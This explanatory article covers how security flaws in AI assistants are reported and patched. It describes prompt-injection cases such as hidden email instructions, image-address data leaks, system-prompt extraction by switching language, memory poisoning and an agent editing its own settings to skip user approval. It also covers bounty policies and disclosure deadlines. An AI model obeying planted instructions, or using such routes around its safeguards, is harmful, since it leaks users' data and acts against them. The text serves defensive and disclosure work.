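# How security flaws in AI products are reported, disclosed and fixed, and why some fixes are slow

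## What is a security flaw in an AI product, and how are flaws normally reported?

ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor are software products built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Like other software, they have security flaws, and people outside the companies find many of them: academics, security firms, independent specialists and occasionally ordinary users. The finder usually reports the flaw to the vendor, the company that makes and runs the product, and waits for a fix. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the customs for this exchange back about 40 years and says they have in many cases shortened the time between a flaw's discovery and its repair.

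### The layers of a product

An AI product combines a model with an application. The application includes the chat window or code editor that the user sees, and the code that assembles text for the model and displays or acts on its output. The application uses data such as past conversations, uploaded files, a mailbox or a web page. It also gives the model tools, which are functions that the model calls by producing text in an agreed format, for example to search the web, send an email, run a command or change a file.

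A fault can lie in any of these layers. In August 2025 the independent researcher Johann Rehberger published about one report a day on AI products, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) summarised the first half of the series in *The Summer of Johann*. One report concerned an Anthropic connector that gives a model access to a chosen folder. The connector checked only whether a requested path started with the permitted folder's name, so a path to a neighbouring folder whose name began the same way could pass. This was an ordinary programming mistake that did not involve the model. Most of the other reports concerned flaws in how the layers work together, which are harder to attribute to a single layer.

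People also reach the same model by many routes. Claude comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, a programming interface or another company's product. In *FLARE-AI*, a study of reporting systems by Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), developers said they need to know the model, its version and the access route to fix a problem. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

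Longpre and colleagues define a flaw broadly, as any conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a written or unwritten policy on an AI system's safety, security or undesirable effects. This includes a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice or leaking a user's emails. Security specialists use the narrower term "vulnerability" for a flaw that an attacker can use to break a security property, such as the secrecy of a user's data. Disclosure practices were developed for vulnerabilities, and each vendor decides which other flaws they cover.

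### How a hidden instruction becomes a data leak

Suppose an assistant summarises email. Someone sends the user a message about lunch and adds, in white text on a white background, a request that any assistant summarising the message end with a fact about penguins. When the user asks for a summary, the application joins the text of the message to the user's request and passes both to the model as one sequence. The user cannot see the white text, but the model processes it like the rest of the message. If the model follows the hidden request, the summary ends with a fact about penguins. This does no harm, but an outsider with no access to the account has controlled part of what the product does.

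A prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that the model reads as an instruction, letting an outsider steer the product against its user. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a stranger's text runs as a database command. Both attacks work because trusted instructions and untrusted material are combined in the same input. Language models cannot reliably tell the two apart by their source, which also makes prompt injection hard to fix by ordinary means.

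A jailbreak differs from prompt injection in that the user writes the input, to get content the vendor has forbidden, and no third party attacks anyone through the product. Willison complains that developers who confuse the terms dismiss prompt injection as a problem of chatbots embarrassing their makers, when the person at risk is the user.

The penguin example becomes a data leak if the assistant can also search the whole mailbox and the application can display images from web addresses. A web address can carry extra text at its end, and the computer that hosts an image can log every address that visitors request. A hidden instruction could therefore lead the assistant to look up something private and add it to the address of an image on an outsider's computer. When the application loads the image, the outsider's computer receives the private text, even if the user clicks on nothing. Image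 loading is then an exfiltration channel, meaning a product feature through which data can reach an outsider.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents theft, because an outsider then has no data to steal, no way to give instructions or no way to get the data out. A single tool can supply more than one. A mailbox, for example, holds private data and accepts text from any stranger. A connector for GitHub, the code-sharing site, supplied all three, since it could read public comments, open private code and publish changes.

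Willison listed cases of this pattern from April 2023 to February 2025 in products of OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Slack, xAI and Anthropic, among others. He wrote that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which data left. Closing a channel is a mitigation, a change that makes an attack harder or less harmful without removing its cause. The model may still act on the hidden text, and data can often leave through other channels. The channels in Rehberger's August reports included diagrams that load images, the lookups computers use to find one another's addresses, and approved web domains where anyone can rent space.

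The trifecta is a test for data theft, but prompt injection can cause other harms too. Rehberger showed in one report that injected text could get GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to edit its own settings so that it ran further commands without asking the user. An attacker could then use those commands to do damage without stealing anything.

### From private report to publication

Most finders practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the vendor privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish the details. The alternative is full disclosure, which means publishing the details whether or not a fix exists. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote a guide for vendors, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), with the National Security Agency and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the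 United Kingdom. The usual steps are as follows, with CISA's advice on them.

1. The finder sends a private report with a summary and usually a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the vulnerability is real. CISA wants vendors to keep this channel apart from customer support, where staff may overlook a report or disclose it by accident.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report, ideally within two or three business days, and triages it. Staff judge whether it describes a real risk to the product and its users, and how urgent that risk is.
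3. Engineers reproduce the vulnerability by repeating the finder's steps. In ordinary software the same steps usually give the same result. A language model's output varies from run to run, so one failed attempt proves little.
4. The vendor scores the severity, commonly with CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System.
5. The vendor develops a fix or a mitigation. CISA suggests letting the finder check it, and looking for other examples of the same kind of mistake.
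6. The vendor, or another authorised body, assigns an identifier, the CVE number.
7. The vendor writes an advisory, a public notice that names the affected products and versions, the root cause, the remedy and any known attacks.
8. Vendor and finder publish on an agreed date. The finder's own account often carries the technical detail.

CISA also asks vendors to offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against finders who follow the stated rules. It asks them to avoid silent fixes, in which a vendor repairs a vulnerability without telling anyone it existed. Customers are less likely to install an update when they do not know what it repairs.

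The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives vendors and customers a common scale for deciding which flaws to fix first. Scores run from 0 to 10, and those of 9 and above count as critical. The scorer answers a fixed set of questions about whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, whether the attack requires an account or some action by the victim, and how badly it would harm the secrecy, integrity and availability of data. The answers are recorded with the score in a short coded string so that others can check them.

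CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list that gives each vulnerability one number. The shared number lets people tell when two companies are describing the same problem under different names. For example, CVE-2025-54132 is the Cursor vulnerability that let diagrams load images from outside addresses; 2025 is the year and 54132 is a serial number. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers, and many are vendors numbering flaws in their own products. The records then go into the US government's National Vulnerability Database, which security teams consult.

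The CVE list is under strain. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*, reported a proposal to write CISA's responsibility for the list into law after what he called a "contracting fiasco" in 2025. By September 2026 the number of CVEs was rising sharply, and Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, reported that outside experts were sceptical of the agency's plan to improve the records.

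### Why finders set deadlines

Without a deadline, the vendor decides when to release a fix. Researchers at Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, including Google's own, had worked without deadlines for over a decade, according to the team's policy FAQ (Google Project Zero, 2019). Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. The team also had growing evidence that attackers were finding the same vulnerabilities, so keeping them private for a long time did not keep users safe.

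Fixed deadlines were already in use by then. *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days* (Menke, 2000) reported a 45-day deadline at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which would publish with or without a patch. The customary 120 days come from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from finders and passes them to vendors. Its *Disclosure Policy* provides for a limited advisory, with advice on protection, if the vendor has no fix and no reasonable explanation by the deadline. The deadline used to be 180 days, and the Zero Day Initiative says the cut helped reduce vendors' time to fix.

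The custom of a 90-day deadline comes from Google Project Zero. By July 2025, the team had counted 2,131 vulnerabilities under that deadline and published only 95 of them without a patch, so vendors had met the deadline in 95.5% of cases. The count since 2015 includes 238 fixes that arrived during a 14-day grace period. This record is strong but perhaps not typical. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over others that had no deadline, and an unknown researcher has less influence. Rehberger gave AI vendors 90 or 120 days, and Willison called the number of flaws still unfixed after that time "alarming".

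From 2021, when a bug was fixed on time, Project Zero waited 30 days after the fix before publishing the details. The delay was meant to cover what Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, called the patch gap, the time between a fix's release and its installation by users. The team dropped the delay in November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, argued that language models now help attackers find vulnerabilities faster and work out an attack from a patch almost at once, so withholding the details protects few people. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gave much the same reasoning, that when one model can find a bug, another increasingly finds it too.

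| Who publishes | Days from report to publication | Some exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 | Sooner under active attack, later if a technical standard has to change |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 | 30, 60 or 90 if an earlier patch was faulty |
| Silvanovich (Project Zero) | 90; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | Separate Google policy for vulnerabilities under active attack |
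| Anthropic, for flaws it finds in others' software | 90; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 if high or critical and 45 otherwise | 7 under active attack; negotiable for hard-to-deploy software |

The two new policies treat severity differently. Anthropic gives vendors less time for the worst vulnerabilities. Silvanovich rejects severity as a basis for deadlines because it affects how much damage an attack does, not whether attackers will find the vulnerability. Vendors told Project Zero that a very short deadline could lead them to handle its reports before more serious ones, which is partly why Project Zero is shortening its deadline in stages. All of these deadlines govern when the finder publishes a flaw. They don't commit Google or Anthropic to fixing their own AI products within the same time.

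### Coordinators and bounties

If a vendor does not answer, or a vulnerability affects several vendors, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which checks the report, contacts the companies and plans publication. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes vendors' statements even when they dispute its assessment, and it can assign a CVE number itself if a vendor declines to. CERT/CC may refuse a valid report because the flaw is low in severity or the center is short of staff, according to its *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. The finder must then deal with the vendor alone.

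Bug bounties pay researchers for finding vulnerabilities, skilled work that vendors used to get free. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* recounts how three well-known researchers started a movement called "No More Free Bugs" as vendors pressed researchers to coordinate with them without pay. Programmes such as the Zero Day Initiative made payment more acceptable. Many vendors now run their own bounties, and whoever pays sets the scope, meaning which products and kinds of flaw qualify.

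## Why can a prompt injection rarely be patched like an ordinary bug?

Parameterised queries fully prevent SQL injection, the attack after which Willison named prompt injection. Programmers write the database command in advance with blanks in it, and the application sends the visitor's text separately to fill them. The database then treats whatever the visitor typed as data.

A language model has no equivalent of the blank in a parameterised SQL query, whose contents the database always treats as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line asking for approval. The model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the request and the CV together. Developers can label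 the CV as data or train the model to prefer the recruiter's request, but this only makes the model less likely to follow the hidden line, because nothing in the model enforces the difference between data and instructions. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have as complete a remedy as SQL injection.

David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to assume that the trick will sometimes work and to limit what happens when it does.

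### What "fixed" can mean

A patch removes the cause of a vulnerability, while a mitigation leaves the cause in place. In *Securing AI*, a CSET policy brief from before ChatGPT's release, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) predicted that machine learning would depend mostly on mitigations. An ordinary vulnerability usually comes from a programming mistake that someone can correct in a few lines of code. Training data shape a model's behaviour, so there is rarely a faulty line to correct. The brief's example was image classifiers, which can be fooled by small changes to a picture. The winning entry in a competition to fix this weakness was trained on over a billion extra images, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. The same kind of altered picture still fooled it more than half the time. Language models today resist attack far better than that, but their engineers still have no faulty line to correct.

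When a vendor marks a prompt injection as fixed, it may have blocked only one wording. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword a request endlessly. A small example comes from Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Rehberger's 2026 account of flaws he had reported in Microsoft's Copilot products. Copilot had protections against revealing its system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions to the model, but printed it when he asked for it in German. Microsoft later blocked that too. Copilot also refused to list its tools, but Rehberger got their names by requesting them in a different file format.

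Retesting is also unreliable, because the same attack can work on one run and fail on the next. Before his talk, Rehberger retried an attack on the consumer version of Copilot and found that Copilot now consistently blocked his document. Microsoft could no longer reproduce the attack either. He thought the most likely explanation was added filtering, but he couldn't see what had changed.

A model update can also weaken resistance to prompt injection. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's resistance score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5, and that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on the coding tests. The scores are averages over many attacks, so they do not prove that any particular old attack began to work again. Still, a vendor that relies on a model's resistance has to retest whenever it changes the model.

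### The kinds of repair

A vendor can train a model to resist prompt injection by generating attacks and teaching the model to keep to the user's task despite them. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and trained it against a population of defending models. In a copy of a public hacking competition, OpenAI found that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. An attacker this strong can supply training examples that people would miss.

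Training a model to resist prompt injection improves every product that uses the model, and users keep all their features. But retraining is expensive, the model may start to ignore legitimate instructions in a document, and new attacks may still succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, including several based on training. Most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Adaptive attackers, who study a defence and revise their attempts until something works, broke most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences mark or repeat the trusted text. Standard attacks had succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time.

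A finder can therefore check this kind of repair only statistically, with many wordings and many runs against a named version of the model.

**Filtering inputs and outputs** means using a separate program, often a second model, to inspect text before it reaches the main model or before the answer leaves. Anthropic tested safeguards on its Chrome browser agent, which acts on web pages for the user. With the Opus 4.5 model alone, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. The company's older safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, and improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

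Researchers disagree about how well filters hold against a determined attacker. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a filter that cleans incoming text, and an attacker with ten rounds of rewriting had only limited success against it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was application code that checked the model's output before it was sent, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But the experimenters had planted the secrets in that test, so the code could search for them, whereas an email assistant has no list of every sentence in the mailbox that should stay private.

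Filters also block some harmless documents. A finder checking a filter has to try rewordings of the attack, as with training, and should also test harmless text on the same subject to see whether the filter detects the attack or only the topic.

A vendor can close the outward channel by having the application's code decide which outside addresses the product may contact, whatever the model writes. Rehberger considers this channel the only part of the lethal trifecta that a vendor can realistically restrict in Copilot, which by design reads both private data and strangers' text. Closing the channel stops data theft through it but doesn't prevent false summaries or deleted files, and users may lose outside images and links.

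Finding every channel through which data can leak is difficult. A preview feature in Microsoft 365 Copilot removed images from the pages it displayed, but Rehberger found that style sheets, and then fonts, could still make the browser contact his server. Microsoft's list of permitted addresses differed between Word, Excel and SharePoint and was often too broad. The company fixed the flaw in March 2026. Google and OpenAI have taken a broader approach, checking an address against their index of public web pages before the product loads it.

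A finder can check whether a channel is closed without using an injection, by openly asking the product to load a harmless file from the finder's own server and then looking for the request in the server's log. The result should be the same every time, but it applies only to that channel.

An application can show the user a risky step and ask them to confirm it before going ahead. This works if the user reads the message and understands the step. Frequent questions slow the work down, and people learn to click through them. The question also has to describe the real action. In one of Rehberger's demonstrations, Copilot summarised a document and asked whether the summary had been helpful. Either answer triggered an instruction hidden in the document, and Copilot silently added a false entry to its long-term memory.

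Anthropic has replaced many of these questions in Claude Code, its coding agent, with an automatic safety check called Auto Mode, the default since mid-August 2026. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes two tests of it. An outside firm working for Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for this product, which succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. Without making any harmful request, it led the agent through a series of ordinary-looking steps that ended with the attacker's code running.

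A finder can test a confirmation step by checking whether the product always pauses before the action, whatever route leads to it, and whether the confirmation message matches what the product then does.

A vendor can restrict the tools and data available to the model while it handles untrusted text. David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have only the tools that the user would give a stranger. The application blocks any other action the model attempts, however the attack is worded.

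Blocking certain actions while an untrusted document is open is a strong defence, but it makes the product less useful. People want an email assistant because it can read a message, look something up and send a reply. A finder can test the restriction by asking directly for a blocked action while an untrusted document is open. The action should fail on every run.

**Removing the feature** prevents its misuse, since no injection can make a model send email if it has no tool for doing so, but users lose the feature's whole benefit. David C goes further and suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. It is easy to check that a feature is gone from one product, but the vendor may offer the same feature in others. Rehberger noted that Microsoft has more than 80 products called Copilot, with different tools and protections.

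### How often injections still succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public measurement. The security firm Gray Swan ran a prize competition with support from AI companies and the British government's AI Security Institute. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 simulated situations where the model used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. Each participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a web page. To win, they usually had to make the model take a specified harmful action and hide it from the user in its final answer.

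Participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 situations that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

These rates are hard to translate into everyday risk. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers seldom do. But the rates also count every failed attempt made while developing a working attack. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models where they had first worked, at least half worked again. A rate of 0.5% therefore means that attackers had to try many texts to find one that worked, but could then use it repeatedly.

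Some of these attacks also worked on other companies' products. Forty-four attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. One template worked in 21 situations and on nine models with only small changes of wording. A finder who reports such an attack to one vendor may have found a flaw in several vendors' products.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since published results for newer models. The figures in the table come from VentureBeat, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). OpenAI separately tests "direct" attacks, which arrive through the chat, and "indirect" attacks, which arrive through tools and outside content.

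| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 129 browser scenarios, adaptive attacker | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% (Opus 4.8: 5.5%) | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own tests | 0.05% direct, 3.77% indirect | TechRepublic |
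| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own tests | 0.01% direct, 2.87% indirect | Cross |

Models are getting better at resisting prompt injection. Willison (2026) quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic calling Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reported similar or better results on every prompt injection test. But it also reported that the model was more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

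The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the companies use different attacks and count success differently. Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported rates from 0% in coding to 78.6% in a graphical interface, with results for between one and 200 attempts. A score of zero covers only the attacks in the test, as Rehberger's result against Auto Mode showed. In November 2026, *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security, reported successful attacks on leading models from every provider it tested, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

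### Repairing the code around the model

Many flaws in AI software do not depend on the model. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components used to build AI systems. Five researchers sorted them by hand and classed only 41 as "LLM-in-the-loop", meaning that an attacker can exploit them only through something the model does, such as writing a database query or choosing a tool. Another 75 were in software built around language models but did not need the model to act. The researchers judged the remaining 2,772 unrelated to language models.

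Open-source components differ from finished assistants such as ChatGPT, where a much larger share of flaws could depend on the model. Still, a flaw in an AI product can be a familiar kind of software bug.

The 41 model-dependent vulnerabilities were unusually serious, with 51.2% rated critical. Ma and colleagues tested how well AI tools could repair them, pairing five repair programs with four models. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every test attack and kept the software working. On average, the tools repaired 25.8% of the model-dependent vulnerabilities, 10.8 percentage points below their rate for the other 75. The best combination repaired about 54% of the model-dependent vulnerabilities and 56% of the others, so some of the difficulty may disappear as repair tools improve. The developers' own patches were also longer for the model-dependent group, with a median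 of 43 changed lines compared with 14 for the others.

One failed repair involved LlamaIndex, a component that let a model write database queries. An attacker could get the model to write a query that created files on the computer. An AI repair tool blocked queries containing certain keywords, but this also rejected harmless queries that contained the word "attach". The human developers instead made the database block the dangerous operation itself, however the query was worded, so ordinary queries still worked.

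In another case, a chat program displayed the model's web code without sanitizing it, so an attacker's code could run in the user's browser. The repair tool's fix sanitized messages at one point in the program but missed those that took another path. The developers' patch sanitized everything just before display.

Both successful patches control what the software does with the model's output, since that output may be malicious. The study tested them by feeding in fixed malicious outputs instead of trying to trick a live model. Such a patch can fully protect a particular operation even if the model remains easy to fool.

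### When is "it cannot be fixed" true?

Vendors sometimes decline reports on the grounds that prompt injection has no fix. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that it may never fully solve the problem, according to The Decoder. That is a fair description of the model, but whether a reported flaw can be fixed depends on how the harm happens.

Conventional bugs in AI products, such as the faulty path check in Anthropic's folder connector, can be patched in the usual way. The harm from a prompt injection can also be blocked, at least in part, when it passes through an operation that the application controls. Microsoft could not guarantee that Copilot would ignore every hidden instruction, but it could stop the preview from loading fonts from a stranger's server. Similarly, LlamaIndex's developers could forbid the dangerous database operation even though they could not make the model immune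 to manipulation.

The claim is much stronger when the attacker wants something the product is supposed to do. In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent email. A hidden instruction made it mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. No data left the mailbox, and marking messages as read is a normal task for such an assistant, just as approving candidates is normal for the recruiter's tool that approves the wrong one. Code cannot easily distinguish these actions from legitimate ones, because they differ in whose wishes the model followed. Training and filters can make the attack rarer. The vendor can also ask the user to check the action, or stop giving the model that task.

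A vendor may choose a weaker fix than the strongest one available. Microsoft reported in December 2025 that it had fixed the attacks on Copilot's memory. Rehberger believes the fix was more training and filtering, which a reworded attack might get past. Unless the user has clearly asked Copilot to remember something, he would prefer it to suggest the memory and wait for approval, which would require an extra click.

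## Where can a finder report a flaw, and what will companies accept?

Anyone who finds a flaw in an AI product needs somewhere to report it and a vendor willing to treat it as a security matter. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for both at 264 AI companies. They found no reporting channel, not even an email address, at 96 (36%), and only 48 (18%) had a policy that mentioned AI flaws. They presented the study at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, but it describes policies as of August 2025.

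### What the policies cover

The companies came from nine product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm. They include makers of models, chatbots, coding assistants and data science platforms, but not firms that only put someone else's chatbot on their website or sell advice on AI. The researchers looked for each company's reporting channels on the main bounty platforms, through search engines, on the company's site and in its security.txt file, a standard file listing whom to contact about flaws. They may have missed a few channels, but a finder would probably have missed those too.

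Of the 264 companies, 40% run a bug bounty, 16% accept reports under a published policy but don't pay for them, and 8% publish only a contact address. Only 8% of companies that develop models lack a reporting channel. Sellers of data science and machine learning platforms lack one in 68% of cases, perhaps because outsiders find those products harder to reach and attack.

The researchers divided the 48 relevant policies into 422 passages and labelled each by subject to see which AI flaws the policies covered. Two researchers separately labelled the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). One researcher then labelled the rest. The team found 140 statements that a particular kind of flaw was in or out of scope, including the following.

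| Kind of flaw | Statements placing it in scope | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a security goal, such as reading another customer's data | 29 of 32 | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 of 22 | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 3 of 11 | 27% |
| Hallucination (a false statement by the model) | 1 of 7 | 14% |

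In places the study also gives 42% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination, which do not fit its own counts.

These percentages cover only policies that mention the flaw. The 71% for prompt injection represents ten statements, so at most ten of the 264 companies had explicitly agreed in writing to consider it. The first row of the table, access to data, is a result of an attack, while the other rows are techniques or kinds of output. All nine statements about access to data placed it in scope, regardless of how the attacker gets in. A finder therefore has a better chance with a report that focuses on the leaked data than with one that focuses on the technique.

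Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles. One profile, "proactive", covers the 46 companies (17%) that tell finders how to report AI flaws. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, use definitions or examples to explain what they want reported. Twenty-nine, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, list AI products or types of flaw with little explanation. The other eight, which at the time included OpenAI and GitHub, kept AI problems out of their main programme but offered a separate form or address for reporting them, without rewards.

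The largest group is the 115 "silent" companies (44%), which have a reporting channel but no rules about AI. The remaining 103 (39%) are "restrictive". Most of these have no channel, and seven refuse AI reports outright. One of the seven, Tripadvisor, excluded its AI product in December 2018, the earliest AI clause in the study.

A company's written policy is a weak guide to what it does in practice. Cursor belongs to the silent group, yet it has patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. Another 49 silent companies take reports through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, whose forms offer AI categories even when the company's own policy has none. A policy that invites reports is also weak evidence of how the company handles them. Piao and colleagues did not track whether companies accepted individual reports or fixed the flaws, and they could not see private bounties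 or internal testing.

Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of 320 publicly reported incidents involving these vendors, but only 5% of the vendors accept reports about such content. The incidents come from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, which favours obvious harms over less visible data leaks, so the true mismatch between incidents and policies may be smaller.

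### Why vendors exclude some flaws

Eight vendors in the study excluded AI flaws without a demonstrable security impact, and seven excluded behaviour they expect from a language model. Five objected that the problem does not reproduce reliably, four judged its risk low, and two said nobody can patch it.

Google said it rejects reports of jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who wrote it, and because preventing all of them may be impossible. The first reason is convincing when the result is a rude joke, but much weaker when the user wants help with a weapon, which would harm other people. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to accept this distinction, since both exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their public bounties but pay selected finders for jailbreaks that get a model to provide dangerous biological information.

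OpenAI gave a version of the second reason, saying that model safety issues are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute such reasoning in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Both study jailbreaks, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. They point to methods that let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. These methods only mitigate the problem, but they let a vendor make good use of a report even when it can't fix the problem permanently.

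Meta was among the companies that cited poor reproducibility. A vendor can allow for varying output by asking for a minimum success rate, as OpenAI now does.

### What seven vendors accept

OpenAI (2026) announced a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for AI risks that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities. It covers attacks in which third-party text hijacks a user's agent and makes it take a harmful action or leak sensitive information, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. Staff may move reports between this programme and the older Security Bug Bounty, which covers flaws that let users exceed their permissions. According to SecurityWeek, the new programme runs on Bugcrowd under the security bounty's rules, with several additions.

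The 50% rule gives finders a clear target, but it excludes less reliable attacks that can still succeed when repeated. If a hidden instruction works in one run out of five and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends five emails has about a two-in-three chance that at least one succeeds.

OpenAI may also reward reports outside its listed categories if they show a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps", so whether a flaw can be fixed still affects whether OpenAI accepts it. OpenAI accepts jailbreak reports only in occasional private campaigns. Finders had three weeks to apply for its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025). Their task was to find one prompt that would make GPT-5 answer ten safety questions on biology and chemistry.

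Anthropic's public bounty covers infrastructure and code. Its policy of 7 May 2026 excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which finders can report by email instead. On the same day, Anthropic closed its separate unpaid programme and directed finders to the bounty. The policy does not mention prompt injection, so a finder has to show that the flaw is in the product's code and not just in the model's answer.

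Under the policy, Anthropic still welcomes reports of commands that get past Claude Code's permission prompt, but will probably close many as duplicates because it is already working on a broader fix. If a user lets the agent edit files without asking, and other software then runs an edited file, Anthropic holds the user responsible.

The table compares these rules with those of five other vendors. "Not checked" does not mean that a vendor lacks such a rule.

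| Vendor | Security reports | Prompt injection and jailbreaks | Severity scale for AI flaws | Promised response | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security bounty | Safety bounty for third-party injection; jailbreaks only in private campaigns | Not checked | None in the safety bounty's announcement | 25 March 2026 |
| Anthropic | Bounty for infrastructure and code | Injection not named; jailbreaks by email or in separate programmes | Draft scale for cyber jailbreaks | Acknowledgement within three business days; no deadline for a fix | 7 May 2026 for the bounty; mid-2026 for the draft scale |
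| Google | Bounty that includes AI products | Injection that affects a victim's account or decisions; jailbreaks through product feedback | Based on impact and probability | Not checked | October 2023 for injection; August 2025 for severity (Piao and colleagues); August 2026 for jailbreaks (Barton-Cooper and Gleave) |
| Microsoft | Bounty that includes AI products | Not checked | Separate table for AI and machine learning flaws | Not checked | August 2025 (Piao and colleagues) |
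| Meta | Bounty that includes AI products | Jailbreaks excluded; injection not checked | Not checked | Not checked | August 2025 (Piao and colleagues); August 2026 for jailbreaks (Barton-Cooper and Gleave) |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Bounty for conventional flaws | Model issues go to a safety email address | Not checked | Not checked | August 2026 (Barton-Cooper and Gleave) |
| Perplexity | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

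A company with a separate address for jailbreak reports may still not answer them. Barton-Cooper wrote to xAI's safety address in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. He attached redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google's feedback buttons let a user mark an answer as unsafe, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave found no acknowledgement, no way to track the complaint and nowhere to describe the method.

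Anthropic runs two programmes for jailbreaks, with very different rules. One of them, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, is for universal jailbreaks that draw out detailed information on biological threats. Finders must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they need permission to discuss a jailbreak outside the programme, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

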